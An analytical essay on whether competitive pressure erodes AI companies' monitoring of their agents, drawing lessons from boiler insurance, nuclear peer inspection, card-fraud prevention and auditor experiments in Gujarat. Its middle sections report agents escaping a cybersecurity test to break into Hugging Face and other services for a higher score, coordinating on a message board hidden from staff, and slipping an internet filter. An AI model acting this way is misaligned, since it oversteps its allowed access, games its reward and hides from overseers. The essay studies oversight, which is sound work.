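| Emissions tests | The driver | Usually | Almost never | People who breathe the air |
| Credit ratings | The company that issues the bond | Yes | Years later, if at all | Investors |
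| Nuclear plants | The owner, under a strong regulator | Rarely, since faults cause outages | Often at once, except for disaster risk | The owner in an outage, the public in a disaster |
| Airlines | The airline, under a regulator | Sometimes, when money is short | Rarely, but very publicly | Passengers, then the airline |
| Clinical trials | The drug company | Partly | When a regulator reviews the data | Patients, and the company if its drug is rejected |
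| Content moderation | The platform | Advertisers often don't, users disagree | Quickly for public posts | Users and other targets of abuse |

The evidence that competition weakens monitoring is strongest where the people being checked can choose a more lenient monitor. Banning repairs at Swedish inspection stations didn't remove leniency, because drivers could still go elsewhere. Taking away that choice, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did, is more promising. More competitors made little difference where customers rarely switched, as with luxury cars in New York.

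Competition can help if whoever pays for monitoring wants problems caught and learns about failures in time. A reactor's owner notices an outage immediately, but a bond investor may wait ten years to learn that a rating was too generous, and by then the agency has collected its fees. A visible failure isn't enough if somebody else bears the harm, which is why even the encouraging nuclear result depends on a regulator.

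Competition could either support or weaken AI monitoring. A business that buys a bookkeeping agent wants errors caught, but it may also prefer the seller whose monitor interrupts least, even if that monitor interrupts less because it misses real problems. Much like a rating agency, an outside evaluator that AI developers choose and pay would have reason to worry about losing the next contract to a rival if its report is harsh.

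A developer that monitors its own research lab is more like the owner of a reactor. But it has less reason to be strict if no regulator can shut the lab down and an agent's misconduct doesn't stop any work.

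## What AI companies and governments have done under competitive pressure

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, citing competition as one reason. Later that year, OpenAI twice decided to pause work in its research lab while it repaired the controls on its agents. The AI industry's short record therefore contains evidence both for and against the idea that competition erodes safeguards. Most of this evidence concerns companies' promises and announcements, because they publish little about their spending.

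### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company would handle AI models that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. Models that reach the High level of dangerous capability need safeguards before release, and those that reach the Critical level also need them during development. Monitoring is one of the safeguards the company can use.

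The framework also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that adjusting won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

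Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 30%. Criminals will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent less harm than before, while honest customers still put up with the interruptions. Under the clause, OpenAI could relax its safeguards to any level above 30% if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. If every developer had the same clause, they couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another indefinitely, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it was reacting to. But if one developer had no safeguards, the others could relax theirs to almost nothing.

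Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used it. The company would have to announce any use publicly, and the safeguards it announced in August 2026 were stricter than before.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's safeguards without the clause. When senior staff judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", and they don't have to announce how much that affected their decision.

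In 2025 The Decoder also noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it needed more automated tests because it was releasing models more often. The shorter reviews could therefore mean that the company was testing faster or testing less.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic first published its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, promising to stop training a more capable model if it couldn't be confident in its safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, on February 24, 2026.

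Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

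This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment at an AI company, because the company itself says so. Anthropic gave up a promise, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that it wasn't lowering any of its existing protections. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been able to put its current safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It gave up the promise because it doubted that it could do the same with later ones. As an example, it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

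Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Dropping a promise early is more honest than breaking it later, but if companies drop promises before keeping them becomes expensive, a promise made today is weak evidence of what a company will do when monitoring costs more.

Another reason, besides competition, was that Anthropic had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A promise to pause at a threshold is hard to keep if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy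 to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has promised to try to follow them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. To be confident of that, it would need to know a good deal about how its rivals monitor their own labs.

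According to GovAI, Anthropic also promised to match a rival's protections if they work better and cost about the same. This would raise safeguards toward the most careful company's level, whereas OpenAI's clause allows them to fall toward that of the least careful. But Anthropic could refuse to match a monitor that costs much more.

Under the new policy, Anthropic aims to do more monitoring in one respect. It wants to have "eyes on everything" in its AI development by keeping central records of all critical work and using AI to search them for misconduct by staff or AI systems. This is a public goal that the company will grade itself on, not a firm commitment. The company can also change the policy quickly, having issued five versions between February and July 2026 after four in the previous two and a half years.

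thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some now expect it to do nothing for safety that would interfere much with its business plans.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services while trying to get a higher score. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

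OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI got a second warning from a test of its unreleased model Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On August 18 it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the wider monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

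OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, according to Forlini. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the break-in had made them more urgent. Under its own 2025 framework, OpenAI also had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and this written commitment may have contributed to the pause. Anthropic had given up a similar commitment six months earlier.

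OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the pause and launched Astra about five weeks after the warning. It may have satisfied its rule by specifying new safeguards in the meantime, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model came near the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document when it announced the pause.

### The second pause

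On September 20 an OpenAI agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had relied on a block on internet access, which failed, and a monitor to catch any agent that got past it. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

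OpenAI resumed AI training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. The company now bars internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had also built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

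OpenAI's August pause covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment. The September pause was broader, although the failure that prompted it (reaching a chatbot) did far less damage than the one behind the August pause (breaking into five services). At least over those two months, OpenAI seems to have become more willing to stop work over a small failure, which is the opposite of safety practices eroding.

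During the second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a full safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", so it isn't yet a rule that could stop a run.

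### What rivals did, and who paid

Anthropic didn't pause in August. The Next Web reported that the company pointed to its 186-page risk report and said it had no need to pause as long as the measures described there held. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. That may have been true, since a company with better controls needs fewer pauses. But a company that wanted to gain ground on OpenAI could have said the same, and outsiders had little way to tell the difference.

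Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that in June Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, and called for a global pause in AI development. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, also mentions security incidents involving AI systems from Anthropic and Meta. Meta's model had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment.

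By September 12 Anthropic had changed its position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improving AI models, and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that Sam Altman expected the leading developers to agree on a plan. Amodei's statement fits the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which one firm's slowdown can lead its rivals to slow down too. But an Anthropic researcher had also just resigned in public and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so OpenAI's pause may have had little influence on Anthropic's change.

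Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, would be an obstacle to a pact. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. It was also unclear how each company would check that the others were keeping to a pact.

Altman accepted that the shift toward safety would have downsides but thought it was worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). On November 30, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. A summary of the proposal, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage. The first check that all developers would have to pass would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify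 how a developer would pass it.

Both companies now argue that a developer can't safely slow down alone for long. This supports the view that every rival must pay for monitoring, since the companies know their own finances better than outsiders do. But they also have an interest in making the argument, because it excuses a company that waits for the others to act.

OpenAI says it won't bill customers for its new monitoring. The Next Web notes that the company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so for now its investors are in effect covering the cost. Their money makes the monitoring easier to keep as long as they accept losses, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could pay for the monitoring out of its sales.

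Monitoring can also make service worse for customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because heavy use of Astra had left it short of computing. Siddiqui attributes the shortage to demand and doesn't mention monitoring. But when chips are scarce, a chip that runs a monitor can't serve a new subscriber, so the company loses sales even if the cost never appears on a bill.

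### Governments in the same race

Governments that want their own AI industries to win face some of the same pressure. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires automatic record-keeping, human oversight, and monitoring after a system goes on sale for high-risk uses such as hiring. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

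The Commission wanted to make European companies more competitive, but it also pointed out that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. It is reasonable to delay the duties until the standards exist. If the duties still don't apply once the standards are ready, competition becomes the better explanation for the delay. The proposal left largely unchanged the act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which matter more to companies like OpenAI. Those rules had also faced pressure. In April 2025 Fortune described a European shift from mandatory to voluntary testing of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

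The US federal government has tried to override state AI laws, arguing in part that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back against China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress still hadn't set national safety rules by September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI wanted mandatory national requirements and would support state legislation until Congress acted.

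California's SB 53 remains one of the main American rules on frontier AI. In November, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment examined how the state should put it into practice (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

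This makes it harder for companies to weaken a written commitment quietly. But the law doesn't set a minimum amount of monitoring, and because companies have to follow what they publish, they have a reason to promise less. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, less than OpenAI's products brought in every hour in late 2025.

California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in could cost OpenAI much more, but the case has barely begun. It also depends on a publicly known break-in, so a win wouldn't directly help regulators find a company that had cut its monitoring but had so far avoided an incident by luck.

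Other governments have mostly chosen voluntary measures. Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute wants to develop better practices with the companies but isn't seeking to make them compulsory.

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Sending an alert costs little, so companies can probably keep that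 promise even if Google and Meta never sign. An agreement to spend a fifth of monitored computing on checks would be much harder to keep if those two stayed out.

### How to tell erosion from adjustment

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after a break-in, an alarming test result and an escape onto the internet, all within about three months. Nobody knows what the company would do after two years without such incidents. American oil companies spent more on compliance after the Deepwater Horizon spill, but they also faced new government rules, while OpenAI imposed most of its new rules on itself. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that whether OpenAI's effort lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify, as The Next Web reported.

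A future cut in spending wouldn't prove erosion, because engineers may find a cheaper way to catch the same misconduct. Steady spending wouldn't rule it out either. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' computing and its monitor catches 90% of the misconduct there. If misconduct is spread evenly, the company catches 81% of it. The table shows how that could change, in invented numbers:

| What happened | Overhead, as a share of monitored computing | Share of agents' computing monitored | Misconduct caught where the monitor runs | Misconduct caught overall |
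|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Engineers build a cheaper monitor | 8% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The company monitors fewer agents | 20% | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| The company makes the monitor less sensitive | 8% | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| New agents are harder to monitor | 20% | 90% | 40% | 36% |

A company that monitored fewer agents could truthfully keep reporting an overhead of 20%, the kind of figure OpenAI has published. Outsiders could detect the change only if they knew what share of all its agent computing the company monitors.

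They would also need test results, because spending alone doesn't show whether a monitor has become more efficient or less sensitive. An outside evaluator could keep a set of recorded incidents that the monitor's builders have never seen, and run the monitor on them every few months. If it still catches 90% of the old incidents but only 40% of new ones, the agents have probably become harder to monitor. If it also misses the old ones, the monitor has become worse. The company should also report how many alarms its staff reviewed and how quickly they responded, since it could cut those staff without changing the monitor.

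Some of these figures could appear in documents that the companies have to publish or have promised to publish. Anthropic plans to issue risk reports every three to six months that describe its monitoring, and its resident evaluators could check the numbers if the company lets them publish their findings. OpenAI has to publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission under the agreements that let it restructure in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote in September that the first report was due soon, and complained that much of the information needed to judge the company's oversight still wasn't public.

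## Which monitoring costs have lasted, and why

The safeguards that AI companies added in 2026 are only months old, so it is too early to tell whether competition will weaken them. Some older kinds of monitoring have lasted for decades. Insurers have inspected steam boilers since the 1850s, and American nuclear plants have had peer inspections since soon after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Banks watch card payments for fraud, and publicly traded companies pay outside auditors to check their accounts.

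### Boiler inspectors with their own money at stake

During the 1850s, boilers in the United States exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Many factory owners expected to lose a worker or two that way.

After a disastrous explosion in England in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but didn't insure them. A company founded in 1859 did both, and Hartford Steam Boiler brought the combination to the United States in 1866. The boiler's owner pays a yearly premium, and the insurer spends part of it on inspectors. Inspection took about half of all premium income around 1916, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. Premiums averaged less than 1% of the insured sum, so inspection cost less than about 0.5% of that sum a year. In 1915 inspectors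 found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous.

An owner couldn't easily skip the inspection, because the insurer's own inspector came to the plant. An insurer could send fewer inspectors, but it would then pay for more explosions. Suppose it spends $50,000 a year on inspection and pays $15,000 in claims. Cutting inspection by a fifth would save $10,000, but if claims then doubled, the insurer would pay out another $15,000. Fitch warned insurers that cutting spending on inspection risked a much larger percentage rise in losses.

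Hartford had no American competitor for 17 years. A rival founded in 1883 failed after what Fitch calls a "brief and somewhat erratic career". By about 1916, thirteen companies sold boiler insurance, and average premiums had fallen from 1–1.5% of the insured sum to less than 1%. The lower rates may have meant less inspection per boiler, but competition hadn't ended inspection.

This happened even though insurers bore little of the cost of the worst disasters. In 1905 an explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. Insurers then considered about $5,000 of cover per boiler a proper average. Ordinary explosions were presumably common enough to justify the inspections.

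Railroads left most of their locomotive boilers uninsured, and these had an especially bad record. Explosions became noticeably rarer only after the federal government took control of how railroads designed, built and inspected the boilers.

### Nuclear plants that pay for one another's accidents

After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect every nuclear plant in the country, and the plants pay for it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change because they recognized that any one utility's actions affect all the others. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

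The utilities also depend on one another financially, because under the Price-Anderson Act the owners of other reactors have to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

One mutual insurer covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). It can charge each member an extra ten times its annual premium, as InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary* reports. A utility that pays $3 million a year could therefore owe another $30 million because a different utility was careless. This gives each utility a good reason to want strict inspections at every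 plant, and none can switch to a more lenient inspector without risking its own insurance.

INPO had an easier start than a similar body for AI companies would have. In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost few customers by paying for safety or by letting another utility's engineers inspect their plants. But INPO survived after many electricity markets opened to competition around 2000.

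Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. If they stay out, they will avoid a cost that their established rivals pay, but an accident at one of their reactors would still damage trust in all the others.

Government inspection is shrinking too. Changes the NRC has made or proposed since 2025, including some adopted in March 2026, cut its basic inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In April 2026 it approved security inspections that use about half the resources they used before (NRC, 2026). The agency points to 25 years of improving performance, so it may be removing checks that found little. But the cuts also follow a presidential order and an act of Congress, and inspection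 may have caused some of the improvement.

INPO has always worked beside a regulator that can close a plant, so its record doesn't show that peer inspection would be enough without one. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission asked whether the oil industry could create a body like INPO, but only "as a supplement to government oversight".

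### Banks that bear part of the fraud

When a thief uses a stolen card number, laws and the card networks' rules determine whether the loss falls on the bank that issued the card, the merchant that accepted it, or the cardholder. Since October 2015, for example, the big networks' rules have generally made an American shop pay for fraud committed with a counterfeit copy of a chip card if the shop couldn't read chips. This puts the loss on the business that could have prevented it most cheaply.

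Fraud prevention costs little relative to what people spend. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* covers debit and prepaid cards from banks with at least $10 billion in assets. In 2023 these banks spent an average of 2.8 cents per transaction on preventing fraud, excluding transaction monitoring, which the Federal Reserve counts as part of the 4.1 cents spent on processing each payment. Watching for fraud therefore cost between 2.8 and 6.9 cents in total, or 0.06% to 0.14% of an average purchase of about $49.

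A bank that stopped watching would soon find out, because customers read their statements and complain about payments they didn't make.

Fraud prevention has also survived a squeeze on revenue. In late 2011 a federal rule capped the fees that large banks collect from merchants on debit card purchases. The banks cut their reward programs sharply, but in 2023 they were spending more per transaction on fraud prevention than in 2011. The rule lets banks that meet fraud-prevention standards collect up to an extra cent per transaction to cover this spending, but banks that handled 89.4% of transactions in 2023 spent more than a cent. They could afford to because the capped fees still exceeded the combined cost of processing, fraud losses and fraud prevention on 99% of transactions.

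The banks have been much better at limiting their own losses than everyone else's. These figures, calculated from the Federal Reserve's totals and shares, give the fraud losses per $10,000 of purchases:

| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that issued the cards | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Fraud more than doubled as a share of spending, yet the banks lost only slightly more. Banks have less reason to stop fraud that merchants and cardholders pay for. But online shopping explains much of the rise in merchants' losses, because merchants bear about two-thirds of the fraud on purchases made without the card present. The Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobby group, complains in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* that merchants pay twice, because their card fees already include an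 amount for the banks' fraud losses.

Cardholders fare worst with prepaid cards, where fraud takes 3.1% of spending and they bear more than half of the loss. Banks still spend 16.6 cents per prepaid transaction on fraud prevention, about six times the overall average.

### Auditors whom the audited company pays

American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Each company chooses its auditor and pays the fee, which can be about $500,000 a year for a small biotechnology company and several million dollars for a larger one. A company that skips the audit is easy to catch because it can't file its accounts, but a careless audit is much harder to detect.

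The worst threat to the system came in 2001 and 2002, when accounting scandals brought down Enron and then its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Congress left companies to choose their auditors, but created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) recount in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

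Outside audits have therefore lasted about 90 years with an obvious conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

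Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when factories can't choose their auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and it could lose its license for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

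The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
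- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Rechecking a fifth of the readings is enough to make regular cheating risky. An auditor who invents results at ten factories, each with a separate 20% chance of a recheck, has only about an 11% chance of avoiding a recheck altogether.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the rechecks showed that 59% did. Auditors also tended to report readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, which looked acceptable without looking too good.

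| | Factory chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the drop wasn't just a result of the new system attracting more honest people.

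About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. If their most extreme readings are capped, the reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. Better monitoring changed behavior where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution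 was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the new system as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some of them probably don't work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, one known for leniency would keep winning business despite the occasional recheck. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor might still make up the numbers. Some evidence suggests the bonus helped, since reported pollution at factories under the new system jumped when the bonus began. But this jump wasn't part of the random comparison, so something else may have caused it.

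Honest auditing cost nearly twice as much as the old kind. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole reform, including pollution equipment, cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They measured the effects for only two years, and warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

Independent auditors are, unsurprisingly, more honest than ones the factory picks and pays, and the blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubts that anyone needed an expensive experiment to learn this. But the experiment also measured the size of the difference, which is useful, and most audit markets still let the audited firm choose its auditor. Inspecting more often was a poor substitute in Gujarat. A grant summary on Grantome reports that it improved compliance only modestly, and at high cost, because officials had to inspect and threaten many factories to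 get a few to clean up.

### What Gujarat did next

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with factories, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which factory, and the factories pay a fixed price.

That didn't guarantee useful audits. In 2022 India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), published a review of audit reports on 26 large industrial sites. CAG's *Other important issues* found that only six reports calculated total air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. Some readings didn't match the regulator's data, and the regulator hadn't asked auditors for the missing figures. CAG concluded that this defeated the "very purpose" of the scheme. The state government replied that its limits apply to the concentration of pollution, not the total, so the missing figures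 matter less than CAG suggests. CAG also didn't test whether auditors were more honest than before 2015. But the regulator was short of people to read the reports, because the state had abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018 while its workload grew.

The reform didn't spread to the whole country either, despite strong evidence for it from the same kind of audit in India. India's national audit rules of 2025 let factories hire their own auditors. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules forbid other financial ties between auditors and factories but don't address the conflict of interest that comes from the payment itself.

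### What the lasting arrangements have in common

A firm keeps monitoring when m ≤ rL + qF + v, and each feature of the lasting arrangements affects one or two terms of this rule.

If every rival pays for monitoring, m no longer includes sales lost to a cheaper competitor. A monitor that doesn't need the firm's business catches more problems, so dropping it would raise the chance of an incident, r, by more. Such a monitor is also more willing to report what it finds, which raises the chance of a penalty, q, as does anything that makes skipped monitoring easy to detect. L is larger when the loss falls on whoever could have prevented it, and F is larger when a firm that fails an inspection can lose its license or insurance.

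| Feature | Term | Boilers | Nuclear plants | Card payments | Listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rival pays | m | No | Yes, so far | Mostly | Yes |
| Monitor doesn't need the firm's business | r and q | No | Mostly | Yes, the bank monitors for itself | No |
| Skipping is easy to detect | q | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if there is no audit at all |
| Loss returns to whoever could prevent it | L | Yes, up to the insured sum | Partly | Partly | Partly |
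| License or insurance depends on passing | F | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The amount customers will pay for monitoring, v, seems to have little effect on whether monitoring lasts. People who buy cloth or electricity rarely ask who inspected the mill's boiler or the power plant's reactor.

Boiler insurance lasted without two of these features. Many owners never bought it, and those who did could choose their insurer, as New York drivers can choose who tests their car's emissions. But an insurer that passes a cracked boiler has to pay if it explodes, whereas a garage pays nothing for the pollution from a dirty car it passes. So a firm can safely choose its own monitor if the monitor has to pay for what it misses. Otherwise the monitor needs another reason to be strict, such as the assignments and rechecks in Gujarat.

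### Survivors, incumbents and formalities

These features may look more important than they are because all four arrangements survived. Other schemes may have had the same features but failed early and left few records. Gujarat's original audit system provides a partial check. Every heavily polluting factory had to pay for an audit, and the state could close a factory or cut off its water and power if it didn't submit one. The system lasted more than a decade, although about three in ten factories sent in no report in a typical year and many of the reports were false. Making everyone pay and threatening severe penalties can therefore help a monitoring cost last even when the monitoring is poor.

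A cost may also last because it protects established firms. Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn’t be HSB* says that Hartford's standards quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. That may have made boilers safer, but it must also have hurt any rival with different ideas. The nuclear startups may suspect that INPO's practices suit large, old reactors better than their own designs.

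The card figures don't support this explanation as clearly, because size is a big advantage in processing payments but not in the rest of the work of stopping fraud. Processing, which includes monitoring transactions, costs 3.6 cents per transaction at the banks that handle the most transactions and 12.1 cents at medium-sized banks. Other fraud prevention costs 2.8 cents at the busiest banks and 1.8 cents at medium-sized ones.

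A monitoring rule can both protect incumbents and prevent harm. But if established firms support it mainly because newcomers can't afford it, its survival is weak evidence that it works.

The more serious objection is that monitoring can last as a formality. A check that catches little may even outlast an effective one, because it costs less and nobody objects to it. Factories in Gujarat kept buying audits at a price that often didn't cover the cost of taking the measurements. American auditors often approved the internal controls of companies that later had to correct their accounts. In both systems, annual spending on audits was a poor guide to how much the auditors caught.

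The best way to find out whether monitoring still works is to repeat some of the checks. Measuring the false reports in Gujarat took a second set of readings from the same chimneys and drains. Card fraud doesn't require this, because victims report it. Nuclear inspection is the hardest of the four to judge. The United States hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island, but such accidents are so rare that it would probably have avoided one even if inspections had become less thorough.

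### Which of these features AI monitoring has

AI monitoring in 2026 has few of the conditions that have made other monitoring costs last. No American law requires OpenAI's rivals to match its spending on monitoring, and OpenAI runs its own monitor. Like a bank that watches for fraud, OpenAI has a reason to catch agents that waste its computing power or damage its systems, but it has less reason to catch agents that harm only other people.

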